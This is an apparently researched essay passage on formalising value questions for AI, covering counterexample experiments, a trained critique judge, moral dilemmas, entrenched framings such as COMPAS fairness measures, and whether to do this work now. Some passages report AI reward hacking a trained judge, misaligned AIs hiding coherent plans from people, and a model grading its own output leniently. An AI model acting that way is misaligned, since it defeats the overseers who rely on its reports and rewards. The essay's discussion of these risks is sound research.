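Counterexamples are only useful if someone can tell which ones are valid. Drucker, Mahowald and three graduate students in philosophy judged 60 counterexamples that Opus 4.5 had produced. On average they accepted 32 percent, while Opus 4.5 accepted 60 percent. Drucker and Mahowald's figures imply that human raters, on average, rejected 53 percent of the counterexamples the model accepted and accepted only 10 percent of those it rejected. A model like this could save people work by discarding weak counterexamples, but its approval is not a reliable sign that a counterexample is valid.

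The human raters also disagreed with each other. Depending on the pair, two raters gave the same verdict on 57 to 78 percent of the counterexamples. One counterexample concerned whether a mother who tells her child "You left the milk out again" is accusing the child of doing something wrong. Three raters thought the case refuted the definition of accusing, one thought the definition handled it correctly, and one found the definition ambiguous.

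This raises a problem for the criterion in the manipulation example, which required two people to agree on at least 90 of 100 new cases. The comparison is imperfect, because applying a definition to a case is easier than deciding whether the case refutes it, and the counterexamples were difficult by design. But an author who demands 90 percent agreement should first try the criterion on a few easy and a few hard cases, since the threshold may be too high for any definition to pass.

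Repairing definitions with cases may still work despite these results. Drucker and Mahowald had no group of people play the same game, and philosophers often take decades to improve a definition. The choice of model also matters. The 50-round chains used GPT-5 and two weaker models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model at the time, played against itself for only ten rounds, and 36 percent of its counterexamples were valid, compared with 21 percent in the mixed chains. Both percentages come from Opus 4.5's own verdicts, so the true figures are probably lower.

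Stronger models have appeared since. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its general index of AI capabilities has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without a reasoning mode. A current model might find better counterexamples in the later rounds. Until somebody repeats the experiment, the safest plan is to let AI suggest cases for a round or two and have people decide which to keep.

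### What a few hundred ratings can teach a small model

Researchers can use expert ratings to train models as well as measure them. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes training Qwen 3.6-27B, a fairly small model, on about 343 LMCA critiques. The researchers measured its error on pairs of critiques of the same position. If experts rate two critiques 0.9 and 0.2 and the model puts them in the wrong order, the error is 0.7. If the ratings are 0.45 and 0.43, the same mistake gives an error of only 0.02. The final figure is an average over many pairs.

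Training closed about half of the gap between the small model and Claude Opus 4.8 on critiques the small model had not seen. In one of the five splits of the data, the error fell from 0.111 to 0.076. Training for four times as long on only 262 critiques reduced it to 0.053. The method might help with questions nobody can check by proof, and it requires little expert time. An expert needs about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique, so 343 ratings would take between 29 and 86 hours if all the texts were short.

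Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. Before training, the model gave a score of 0.9 or more to 29 percent of the model-written critiques that an expert had rated 0.1 or lower, and to 10 percent of equally bad critiques written by people. After training, both figures were zero.

The untrained model may have rated critiques on fluent, confident writing rather than good reasoning. Part of the difference may also come from how researchers chose the critiques. They used AI judges to find difficult model-written examples, so the dataset contains disproportionately many bad critiques that fool AI judges. The result resembles Opus 4.5's lenient grading of its own counterexamples. A system that writes its own objections and then grades them could easily collect hundreds of bad ones.

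The trained model may have learned to recognise writing style instead of mistakes. In LMCA, model-written critiques are more often weak, while long critiques by the researchers are almost always strong, so a model can do well by predicting who wrote the text. To test this, the researchers reworded the critiques, and the trained model kept its advantage. Results on Mandarin translations were less clear after short training but much better after long training, at least in the one case they tried. These results rule out the simplest explanation, that the model had memorised particular wording. It could still rely on cues that survive rewording, such as how many separate points a critique makes.

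A natural next step would be to train another model to write critiques that the judge rates highly. The researchers expect reward hacking to be a major challenge, meaning that the model could learn to exploit weaknesses in the judge without writing better critiques. Benzmüller could close the loophole in his proofs about Gödel's axioms with an exact condition, but a loophole in a trained judge would be much harder to find, because nobody can read the rule it applies.

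Some people think nobody should deliberately improve AIs' conceptual reasoning. *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* (williawa, 2026) argues that today's AIs are safe largely because they are relatively weak at it. On this view, AIs are already somewhat misaligned, meaning that their goals differ from what people intended, and better conceptual reasoning would help them turn those goals into coherent plans that they hide from people. The supporters williawa criticises accept that this is an important danger, but expect the skill to help safety research more than it helps misaligned AIs. The dispute affects rated arguments more than definitions and test cases, because a few hundred ratings can be used directly to train general judgement, whereas six cases about manipulation teach a model very little about anything else.

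### Recognising what matters in a messy situation

In all these experiments, somebody had already written the problem up clearly. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can do without that help. They gave six models 12 moral dilemmas from published research and asked them to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they matter, reach a conclusion and say what else they would need to know. Members of the public answered the same questions. Another 590 people then compared the answers in pairs, without being told which came from a model. Every model did at least as well as the public on all five tasks.

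The second experiment used 12 new dilemmas. Kilov and colleagues removed morally loaded language and mixed the important facts with irrelevant ones. This time three of the six models did significantly worse than the public at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's performance fell the most, though only moderately. Based on the published estimates, its list of relevant features would beat one written by a member of the public about 53 percent of the time in the first experiment and 41 percent in the second. The models did about as well as people at giving reasons and drawing conclusions.

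There is reason for caution because twelve dilemmas about personal relationships cover little of ethics, and the models date from 2024 and early 2025. The researchers also picked the best of several human answers to each dilemma but used each model's first answer. That gave people an advantage, but it can't explain the drop because it was the same in both experiments.

If current models still have this weakness, that is one reason to state value questions precisely. The writer decides which features matter, the step where these models did worst, and leaves the steps where they did well. But a model that struggles to notice relevant facts may also fail to notice that the statement leaves one out. The manipulation example doesn't mention whether the target is poor or desperate. A person might object to that omission before applying the definition, while an AI system might not. Writers could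 guard against this by also giving the system a few full, untidy descriptions of real situations and asking what the statement has missed.

Professional philosophers did no better than the public on any of the tasks in the second experiment. Perhaps philosophical training doesn't help with everyday dilemmas, or perhaps the judges, who were members of the public, didn't recognise expert reasoning. A criterion that counts how many ordinary readers prefer an answer could miss expert reasoning for the same reason.

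### Cases, ratings or both

People who prepare a value question for later AI systems should probably supply both test cases and rated arguments. An AI system can apply a definition to thousands of cases without help, but when the definition conflicts with the verdict on a case, someone has to decide which to change. Rated arguments record how experts decide. A definition with cases also gives the raters a clear target, which would have prevented many of the disagreements in LMCA.

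Irving's interview suit counts as manipulation under the candidate definition but not under the agreed verdict. Someone could argue in a position text that the definition is therefore wrong. One critique might be that Irving really is trying to mislead Tonya, and that people excuse him only because everyone does the same. Another might be that employers like suits. The second is true but irrelevant to whether he manipulates her, so it should get a high rating for correctness and a very low one for centrality. A dozen such critiques, rated by several people, would give a later system much more information about the case than the words "not manipulation".

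Some precautions would take little effort. Several people with different moral views could rate each critique before discussing it, and researchers could publish every rating as well as the average. They could keep some ratings secret until they had used them to test whether a system had learned to judge arguments or only to please a particular judge.

It is still uncertain whether a model that rates arguments well can also write good philosophy. The *AI Philosophy Competition* should provide some evidence. Entrants submitted essays written mainly by AI, and the judges include David Chalmers and Hilary Greaves. The organisers expect to announce the results at the end of January 2027.

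Philosophers may be tempted to change the standard as AI gets closer to meeting it. *A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) describes a study that followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years. As they recognised that AI was good at the formal side of philosophy, they drew sharper boundaries around what they considered genuinely philosophical thinking. They may have changed their standard because AI was close to meeting it, or they may have learned from experience that formal skill is only a small part of the subject. It would be much easier to tell which if they had written down their criteria and rated some examples at the start.

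## Cases where an exact framing may have hardened too early

The mathematicians who maintain the Formal Conjectures collection expect some of its statements to be wrong, and they correct mistakes when someone finds them. A faulty statement of a value question may be harder to withdraw, because researchers, programmers and lawmakers who have built on it have a reason to keep it. If such entrenchment is common, stating value questions precisely now could do more harm than leaving them vague.

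Critics have complained that an exact framing hardened too early, or something like it, in population ethics, in research on fair algorithms and in a huge online survey about self-driving cars. We can't tell from these cases how common the problem is, because we picked ones that people had complained about. They do show how the problem starts and what it takes to undo.

### The conclusion that theories had to avoid

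Parfit looked for a theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. Many later researchers treated avoiding it as an adequacy condition, which any acceptable theory must meet. In the encyclopedia entry *Repugnant Conclusion*, Ryberg (2019) describes the "cardinal philosophical task" as answering the questions of population ethics without having to accept the conclusion.

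The condition led to a lot of work, including Arrhenius's impossibility theorem. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* calls population ethics a very fruitful area, with implications for all of moral and political philosophy, and credits Parfit.

In 2021, 29 researchers, mostly philosophers and economists, objected that the conclusion was getting too much attention. In a short joint statement, Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues (2021), in *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, agreed on three points:

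- A theory isn't inadequate just because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion.
- The fact that many plausible principles imply the conclusion is no reason to doubt that ethics makes sense.
- Other properties of a theory matter too, and may prove decisive.

They denied only that a theory has to avoid the conclusion. They didn't say that the conclusion is true, or even that avoiding it is no advantage.

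The signatories disagree about why. Some distrust the intuition behind the condition, because people are bad at imagining huge populations and at adding up many small amounts. In the earlier example that started with 100 people at 10, each person in the final population had a welfare of only about 0.12, but all 105 million had about 12 million units in total, compared with 1,000 for the original hundred. People may also picture a life "barely worth living" as a bad life, when by definition it is slightly good. Other signatories think that no real decision would involve such a choice, or that "a life worth living" may have no clear meaning until we have a ranking of populations.

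The statement also includes an argument that the condition is less selective than it looks. Average utilitarianism ranks populations by their average welfare, so it seems to avoid the conclusion. But suppose that 100 people in the past had terrible lives, at −10 each, and nothing we do can change that. We can now add either 10 people at 100 or 2,000 people at 1:

- With 10 people at 100, the average is (−1,000 + 1,000) ÷ 110 = 0.
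- With 2,000 people at 1, the average is (−1,000 + 2,000) ÷ 2,100 ≈ 0.48.

Average utilitarianism therefore implies that it is better to add the 2,000 people whose lives are barely worth living. It passes a test that compares whole populations but fails a very similar test that compares additions to a population. Anyone who chose average over total utilitarianism because of the Repugnant Conclusion was relying on a distinction that may not matter.

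In a 2017 article, Parfit called his earlier reasoning a mistake, because people can't justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that the conclusions are implausible. The signatories acknowledge that he might never have agreed with their three points.

The condition's exactness did help people find the problem. The impossibility theorems showed what must be given up to avoid the conclusion, and some signatories now read those theorems as strong arguments for accepting it. A vague unease about crowded worlds might have lasted much longer. But the correction was slow. Torbjörn Tännsjö, one of the signatories, had argued for accepting the conclusion in 2002, and Michael Huemer had defended it in 2008. The statement mostly summarises arguments already in print. Its twenty-nine signatures probably make it easier for a junior researcher to drop the condition, though they don't make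 the arguments any better.

Responses since then have been mixed. In *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, two of the signatories, Budolfson and Spears (2022), later asked whether the conclusion matters much for theories of value or for public policy. In *Population ethical intuitions*, Caviola et al. (2022) found that members of the public more strongly preferred the population with the better total welfare after being prompted to reflect. This fits the suspicion that first reactions are unreliable, but it is far from accepting the Repugnant Conclusion. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025) cites the 2021 statement and continues the old search. This is consistent with the statement, because avoiding the conclusion may still be desirable.

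Knutsson (2024) makes a very different criticism of the field. He thinks philosophers had published largely correct answers by the 1990s, and that others overlooked or rejected them because of questionable assumptions. One example is Clark Wolf's theory, which ranks outcomes by how much misery they contain and uses other principles only to break ties. This theory violates Arrhenius's priority condition, on which enough very happy people can make up for one person whose life is slightly bad. Knutsson denies that anyone's happiness can make up for someone else's misery, so Arrhenius's theorem doesn't trouble him. He also quotes Hermann Vetter, who warned in 1969 against making the permissibility of having children "a condition of adequacy for any ethics".

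Entrenchment may not be the main reason for this neglect. Knutsson believes that the best possible population is an empty one, which many people would find harder to accept than the Repugnant Conclusion. Participants in Caviola et al.'s study thought it was good to create new happy people. But Knutsson also suggests that people who consider these questions solved are less likely to spend their careers on them. He doesn't measure this effect, but it is plausible, and it could also influence who volunteers to write exact questions for AI systems.

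### Two exact meanings of a fair risk score

Fairness measures can affect who waits for trial in jail, whereas a questionable condition in population ethics mostly takes up philosophers' time. In May 2016, journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, was biased against Black people. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) describes the dispute that followed. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were not arrested again within two years, Black defendants were 1.9 times as likely as white defendants to have been labeled "high risk". Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the label meant the same thing for both groups, because similar shares of the Black and white defendants who received it went on to reoffend.

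Both sides had an exact definition of fairness, and both were right about the data. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why. Let *p* be a group's base rate, the share of its members who will reoffend. Let precision be the share of people with a high-risk label who reoffend, and let the miss rate be the share of reoffenders who don't get the label. The false positive rate, the share of people who won't reoffend but get the label anyway, is then

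false positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate).

If a test has the same precision and the same miss rate in two groups with different base rates, its false positive rates for the two groups must differ. Suppose 50 percent of Group A and 20 percent of Group B will reoffend. In both groups, the test has a precision of 80 percent and misses 20 percent of the people who will reoffend.

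| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly labelled high risk | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly labelled high risk | 100 | 40 |
| Won't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A harmless person in Group A is therefore four times as likely to get the label as a harmless person in Group B. We could equalise the false positive rates by wrongly labelling 160 people in Group B instead of 40. But the label would then be right for only half the people who get it in Group B, and still for 80 percent of those who get it in Group A.

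In the Broward County data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. If precision and miss rates were equal across the two groups, the formula would give Black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. The real gap was wider, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of reoffenders among Black defendants than among white defendants.

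*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for numerical scores. The first condition is that a score means the same thing in each group. The second is that the groups have equal average scores both among people who reoffend and among people who don't. A method can meet both conditions only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate. Even meeting them approximately requires being close to one of those exceptions. The theorem applies to human judges as well as software.

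Kleinberg and colleagues don't recommend which condition to give up, and Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. But exact definitions let computer scientists design programs to satisfy a chosen measure and audits to detect violations. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe one paper that offers a "fair wrapper" for any program that sorts people into categories.

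Selbst and colleagues think this research usually leaves out too much of the system around the program. A risk tool produces a score, but a judge decides what happens to the defendant. Suppose a tool wrongly labels 10 percent of the harmless people in each group as high-risk. If the judge detains everyone with that label in one group but only half of them in the other, 10 percent of the harmless people in the first group are detained and 5 percent in the second, even though the tool's error rates are equal.

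Critics also object that a formula can capture only part of a legal idea. Under a US guideline, regulators treat hiring as suspect if one group's success rate is below 80 percent of another's. In court, the employer can respond by showing that its test is related to the job, and the person who sued can then show that the employer refused to use an equally effective but less discriminatory alternative. Computer scientists turned the 80 percent threshold into a measure of bias but left out these arguments. This is an example of Strawson's worry that making a concept exact can change the subject, and here the change can affect real job applicants.

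Green's deeper criticism applies even to a perfect test, which would satisfy all these measures. In the example, it would label exactly 500 people in Group A and 200 in Group B. If judges detained everyone it labeled, Group A would still have two and a half times as many people in jail. Green argues that when discrimination has caused the difference in base rates, these detentions would punish a community for how others have treated it, while appearing fair.

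Green would therefore change what happens before and after the prediction. Better access to education, welfare and housing could narrow the gap in base rates, and courts could respond to high risk with help instead of jail. Several jurisdictions have stopped seeking pretrial detention for people arrested for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and have observed no increase in reoffending. What the measures mean depends heavily on how courts respond to high risk. If a high-risk label led to free job training, false positive rates of 20 and 5 percent would mean that a larger share of the harmless people in Group A got training they didn't need, which few of them would complain about.

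Supporters of formal measures have a good reply, which Green also reports. Exact measures force people to state trade-offs that judges would otherwise make without telling anyone. Equal base rates are also one of only two exceptions to the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, which raises the question of why the rates differ. And judges have to decide about defendants now and can't wait for better schools.

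The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Selbst and colleagues consider most individual contributions to the field excellent on their own terms. Green accepts formal measures when the disparities don't reflect social hierarchy and the decisions don't make that hierarchy worse. In *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025) develop the criticism further. They want designers, critics and policymakers to pay more attention to the political conditions that shape a design. The measures themselves seem sound, but it was a mistake to treat a fair prediction as a fair policy.

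### Forty million answers to one kind of question

The Moral Machine was a website that asked people how self-driving cars should behave in a crash. In each scenario, the car couldn't avoid killing somebody, and the visitor had to pick one of two outcomes. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 40 million decisions, collected in ten languages from millions of people in 233 countries and territories. The researchers found three major clusters of countries with different preferences, and hoped the results would contribute to "socially acceptable principles for machine ethics".

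The answers seemed to show that people want cars to favour some lives over others, such as the young over the old and the rich over the poor. But a visitor who thought age should make no difference had no way to say so. Suppose only 10 percent of visitors want cars to save the young, while the other 90 percent think age should make no difference and choose at random. The young would then win 55 percent of the choices. If the 90 percent instead broke the tie by saving the young, because the scenario gave them no other basis for choosing, the young would win every time.

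Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested this concern with a different format and concluded that the apparent preference for inequality came from the Moral Machine's design. The Moral Machine's enormous sample couldn't have fixed this, because more answers reduce random error but don't add a missing option.

A broader objection is that the experiment treated a rare dilemma as representative of the ethics of driving. Drivers almost never have to choose which of two people to kill, but they constantly decide how fast to pass a school, how much room to leave a cyclist and how long to make the people behind them wait. Because the survey didn't cover these everyday decisions, a car company could follow its results perfectly and still build a car that drives too fast.

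The dilemma is still useful as one test case among many. Ordinary driving also shifts risk between people. A car that moves over to give a cyclist more room gets closer to oncoming traffic, and a stark dilemma makes that kind of trade-off easy to see. Forced choices are also useful when someone really does have to choose. But answers to "whom should the car kill?" don't justify a general policy, because the survey leaves out the probabilities that matter most on an ordinary road.

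### How to recognise entrenchment

Many researchers may adopt the same condition simply because it is useful. Mathematicians don't defend their axioms in every paper. A condition's age is also weak evidence that it was fixed too early, because a correct condition should last at least as long as a mistaken one.

It is more worrying if people keep citing a condition without giving a reason for it while objections accumulate. Researchers could measure this by randomly sampling papers from each decade and recording whether the authors argue for the condition, cite someone who does, or merely assume it. Population ethics shows some signs of the problem. *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision* describes adequacy conditions as ones that "everyone seems to agree" on, but Knutsson rejects several of those in Arrhenius's theorems. Without such a count, we can't tell how many authors had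 stopped thinking about the condition and how many had considered the objections and rejected them.

Tools and laws can keep a formulation in use even after people stop believing in it. The best evidence comes from fairness measures. According to Green, government rules on algorithms in the United States, Canada and the EU often treat bias as a statistical property to test for. The most widely used idea of fairness is the one Northpointe relied on, that a score should mean the same for every group. It is popular partly because machine learning programs usually satisfy it without extra work. US antidiscrimination law would also generally prevent people from giving it up for a rival measure. It may be the right measure, but it would be hard to replace even if it were the wrong one.

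Some of these framings are also much harder to revise than others. A philosopher can drop a condition by writing a paragraph, although a hostile referee may make that difficult. Bigman and Gray published their correction to the Moral Machine 17 months after the original paper, and they changed little more than the format of the questions. Someone who wants to change how courts use risk scores may need new legislation, new software and new contracts.

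On this evidence, the fairness measures are the most entrenched and the Moral Machine the least. All three formulations were fairly exact, so exactness alone doesn't explain the difference. How quickly institutions adopt a formulation and how much they build on it matter more. An exact question about fairness is fairly safe while only philosophers and AI systems work on it, but it becomes much riskier once a regulator writes its verification criterion into law.

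### How AI could make it worse or better

AI could make it much easier to build on a bad formulation. Suppose AI systems write ten thousand papers that assume one definition of "better off" and people write fifty that question it. Later models trained on both may treat the definition as uncontroversial. The experiment in which AI agents mostly worked on gaps that people had marked suggests that such systems will rarely assess whether a gap is worth filling. Early definitions are also hard to change in a formal library with a million lines of proofs, because changing one can break thousands of theorems.

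However, the same library makes it easy to find out what depends on a definition. Someone can delete a condition and see which proofs fail, which nobody can do with forty years of philosophy articles. An AI system could then try to repair each broken proof using a rival condition. For example, it could work out which results in population ethics still hold if theories no longer have to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. If most do, researchers will lose little by dropping the requirement.

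AI can repair a proof in minutes, but it would help less with institutions because it can't repeal a law. Searching through rival answers, or even rival definitions, also isn't enough when the list of possible actions is wrong. If the formal problem contains only "detain" and "release", a system that tries every combination of error rates will never suggest offering defendants help. Similarly, a system that tries a million variations of the Moral Machine's crashes will never suggest that the car should have slowed down earlier.

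### Safeguards

One precaution is to publish several rival statements of a question that differ in what they hold fixed. For risk scores, these might be:

- If judges detain everyone above a certain score, which error rates should be equal across groups?
- If courts can respond to risk with detention, supervision or practical help, which combination treats the groups fairly?
- If a government has a fixed budget, how should it divide the money between predicting crime and reducing the gap in base rates?

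Considering the second question may make an answer to the first irrelevant, which is a good reason to ask them together. But rival statements by the same few people will probably share assumptions, so at least one should come from someone who thinks the others are mistaken. In population ethics, for example, someone with Knutsson's views would write a very different list of conditions from Arrhenius's.

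Authors can also record why they included each condition and what would persuade them to drop it. If the only reason for a condition is that violating it seems absurd, evidence that people misjudge large numbers counts against it. Each author should give their own reasons, since the signatories of the 2021 statement reached the same position by different arguments, and some reject the arguments others used. Recorded reasons aren't always the real ones, but they give critics specific claims to dispute.

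Dated versions, like those in the mathematical repository, would help researchers more than lawmakers, because a regulation that cites version 2 will still cite it after version 3 appears. An expiry date might work better. For example, a regulator could approve a fairness test for five years, after which someone would have to argue for it again. But courts and companies need stable rules, and every renewal would give lobbyists another chance to weaken them.

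People should also let AI systems answer that a question is badly posed. A visitor to the Moral Machine who wanted cars to ignore age needed this answer, as does someone who thinks that "a life worth living" has no meaning until we have a ranking of populations. To stop systems from using this answer to avoid hard questions, the verification criterion could require them to name the faulty assumption, describe a case where it matters and propose a better question. People who disagree about the original question could often still agree on whether a system had met these requirements.

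It is uncertain how well AI systems would use the option to reject a question, especially if their training rewards them for producing answers. Researchers could test them on a mix of sound questions and questions with a known defect, counting the defects they miss and the sound questions they reject. Human experts would still have to judge the systems' complaints about questions with no previously known defects. Some of those experts should have no papers, products or laws that depend on the wording.

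## Whether to do this work now or leave it to later systems

There is a case for waiting if early wording can become hard to change, and later AI systems may be able to write better statements anyway. The proposal therefore depends on its fourth claim, that writing the statements now is better than waiting. The evidence is weak. Nobody has data on how much philosophical groundwork helps AI systems that don't exist yet, so both sides rely on a few people's judgement and some very simple models. Much of the debate also comes from one research organisation, Forethought, which studies how to prepare for advanced AI.

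### The case for waiting

The most direct argument for delay is in *Which questions can't we punt?*, which Lizka Vaintrob, a researcher at Forethought, posted in February 2026. To punt a question is to leave it for later. The piece is about AI strategy, or how people should handle the arrival of advanced AI, but most of its reasoning also applies to ethics. Researchers have more questions than time. At some point AI will do an enormous amount of research, and today's work on a question could then prove to be worth a tenth or a hundredth of what it seemed. The exceptions are work that informs decisions people have to make before then and work that makes AI help arrive sooner or work better.

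The piece's guess is that in about five years the world will be able to do 100 times as much strategic research as it can today, though this could take anywhere from 18 months to 15 years. It recommends that researchers assume until then that questions about the later period, such as how to divide up galaxies, can wait unless someone has a specific reason why they can't. It still recommends a low-effort first attempt at many of these questions, in case the judgement that they can wait is wrong.

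Part of the proposal still holds despite this argument, because the piece includes clarifying foundational questions among today's priorities. AI might learn to do research within a fixed set of concepts before it can devise good new ones, in which case clear concepts from people would stay useful for longer. This clarifying work includes deciding what "manipulation" should mean, but not deriving the consequences of fifty rival definitions, which can wait.

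A footnote in the piece suggests that idealised questions about the distant future sometimes crowd out messier ones about the next few years, partly because they are easier to formalise. People who set out to state value questions exactly will be tempted in the same way. It is easier to write down conditions for ranking infinite futures than to say when an AI assistant may flatter a customer, but only the second question is likely to come up next year.

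### How far later AI work lowers the value of work today

The philosopher Toby Ord answered the piece in a comment. Suppose there is some chance *p* that AI will do more than 100 times as much work on a question as people could do now, and that otherwise it will add almost nothing. If a year's work on the question is worth 1 without the AI work and 0.01 with it, its expected value is

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0.01.

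When *p* is 50 percent, this comes to 0.505, so the prospect of AI help about halves the value of working now. At 90 percent it is 0.109, roughly a tenfold fall. Ord points out that halving often won't change what a particular person should do, because the best topic of one kind can easily be more than twice as valuable for them as the best topic of another. He therefore treats the chance of later AI help as one factor in choosing a topic, rather than using it to rule topics out.

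He also considers how a whole community should divide its effort. He assumes logarithmic returns, meaning each doubling of the total work on a question adds the same amount of value. The value of one more researcher is then inversely proportional to the number already working on that question. Suppose 160 researchers have to choose between three equally important questions, and the chances that AI will make their work redundant are 0, 50 and 90 percent. They should assign roughly 100, 50 and 10 people respectively, so even the work most likely to become redundant deserves more than a token effort.

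Forethought's Owen Cotton-Barratt thinks *p* can be much higher than 90 percent for some questions. He suggests that people before the industrial revolution could reasonably have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space strategy before anyone reached the Moon. Ord thinks few questions justify so much confidence. People outside the leading companies may not have access to the best systems, and ideas may need time to spread before a decision. AI may also become good at engineering well before it becomes good at philosophy, which seems the most serious of these risks for value questions. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to pin down when AI will start to transform the world, so it would be odd to be much surer about the order in which its abilities will arrive.

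Cotton-Barratt also doubts that all this should be treated as a simple discount. Someone who works on a question in case AI help never comes should plan for that situation, for example by writing for human readers. And people may be able to make timely help more likely. Ord agrees that this could be important, but his formula doesn't include it.

### Adding a term for work that helps later AI

The following extension of Ord's formula is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let *a* be the value of a year's work if no AI help arrives, and let *h* be what the year adds by making the AI work more useful if it does arrive. Then

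value = (1 − *p*) × *a* + *p* × (0.01*a* + *h*).

For a year spent trying to answer the question, *a* is 1 and *h* is 0, which gives Ord's formula again. For a year spent stating it, suppose *h* is 0.4 and *a* is 0.3, because human philosophers would also benefit from a clearer question. Waiting means spending the year on an unrelated project worth 0.3 whatever happens.

| Chance of overwhelming AI work | Answer now | State now | Wait | State now, if AI could write an equally good statement |
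|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 50% | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.03 |

With these numbers, people should try to answer the question themselves if *p* is below about 64 percent and state it if *p* is higher. But if AI could state the question equally well, *h* is 0, and people should wait if *p* is 90 percent.

Under logarithmic returns, a small improvement in productivity is enough to justify setting *h* at 0.4, even when the AI work makes a year of answering nearly worthless. Suppose people have already spent 10 years of work on a question. One more year adds ln(11/10), or about 0.095. If AI contributes another 1,000 years of work, the extra human year adds only ln(1,011/1,010), or about 0.001. A statement of the question that makes all that work 4 percent more productive adds ln(1.04), or about 0.039, which is about 0.4 times what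 the year of answering would have added without AI. This gain is the same whether AI does a thousand years of work or a million.

A bad statement is dangerous for the same reason. If it wasted half of the later work, the loss would be ln(2), or about 0.69, nearly 18 times the gain. A chance of just over 5 percent of this would cancel the gain. Anyone who favors stating questions now should therefore care a great deal about keeping the statements easy to revise.

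Returns may not be logarithmic for value questions. If no amount of argument can settle a question, making argument 4 percent more productive won't help settle it.

Some questions may also be better left vague for now. Ord gives an example from forecasting. When someone objected that his definition of transformative AI was vague, he replied that he knew of no crisp definition that would serve the same purpose. Forecasters who instead predicted the year in which AI will be able to replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs would get stuck on the final 1 percent, which might include jobs that people keep for legal or personal reasons. They would also have to forecast how that date relates to what they care about, such as the deadline for making AI safe. A value question whose precise substitute is equally awkward would have an *h* close to 0.

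### Whether AI will be good at philosophy anyway

Stating questions would also add little if AI became good at philosophy without that help. Bentham's Bulldog makes the case for this in a guest essay Forethought published in July 2026. Philosophy needs few experiments, so AI could do it quickly. People also seem to know some things that nobody can verify, such as that stars still exist after receding beyond the visible universe. Evolution gave our ancestors a general ability to reason that turned out to work for philosophy, even though it didn't select them for true philosophical beliefs. AI might acquire such an ability in the same way. A world with advanced AI would also have a vast amount of labour for inventing better methods.

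The essay rates current models' philosophical answers as better than most undergraduates' but worse than doctoral students'. In its least ambitious scenario, models improve until they are somewhat sharper than the best living philosophers. They would then be sensible advisers, but the best philosophers are nowhere near agreement, and the models might not be either. According to the essay, people would then probably miss out on most of the value the future could have.

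Its more ambitious plans are the two described at the start. In one, philosophers grade AI systems, which then grade their successors. People could run this process several times with different AIs and trust the conclusions on which they converge.

The essay itself raises two problems with this. An ideal follower of Kant might reason exactly as well as an ideal utilitarian, in which case better grades would never lead them to agree. And at some level the graders might no longer be able to recognise work better than their own. Agreement between the ladders is also weaker evidence than it looks if all the AIs learned from much the same text.

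Who grades the first generation matters as well. A commenter on *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* observes that an analytic philosopher, who values explicit argument, and a follower of Jacques Derrida would each dismiss the other's work as bad philosophy. If only one of them grades the first generation, later generations may inherit that person's taste. Precise statements can't settle which tradition is right, but people could keep a set of test cases out of the training data and give the same cases to the first and tenth generations. This would at least show how far the verdicts had moved.

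In the other plan, Shulman's, people choose between habits of reasoning by how well they do on questions whose answers can be checked. Systems might differ in whether they rely on intuitions about particular cases or on general principles, and in whether they prefer simple theories or ones that fit the data more closely. One limitation acknowledged in the essay is that success on checkable questions may be weak evidence about ethics, because it might mostly require finding simple theories that fit the data.

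Suppose two systems forecast elections equally well, but only one of them gives much weight to the intuition against the Repugnant Conclusion. We can't tell from their forecasting records which to believe about population ethics. The essay suggests mixing the views of the best systems, which would dilute any one system's peculiarities but wouldn't remove an error they all share.

Bentham's Bulldog also considers whether an AI that can't feel pain could understand why pain is bad. Current models already classify pointless agony as bad, presumably because they learned it from human writing. If that isn't enough for understanding, the essay suggests building conscious AIs to do the moral thinking. But people would then need to know what they owe those AIs, which is another value question.

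### Reasons to expect AI to be weak at philosophy

Wei Dai worries that later systems may not become good at philosophy by default. *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024) compares philosophy with human hands, which image generators used to get wrong, often by adding a sixth finger. Good examples of both made up only a small part of the training data. But hands were easier to fix, because people could take more photographs, understood the anatomy, and could see at a glance when a hand was wrong. Image generators have since mostly learned to draw hands, as this reasoning predicts. In philosophy, people can't quickly produce more good examples, don't have a good explicit account of how philosophical reasoning works, and struggle to tell whether a system has improved.

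Verification criteria and test cases would help mainly with the last of these problems, and rated arguments would add some good examples. AI's scores on conceptual reasoning have risen steadily since Dai wrote, so the gap may be smaller now. Dai also warned that if AI seemed to get better at philosophy without really doing so, far more people would rely on it, and it could be hard to talk them out of it.

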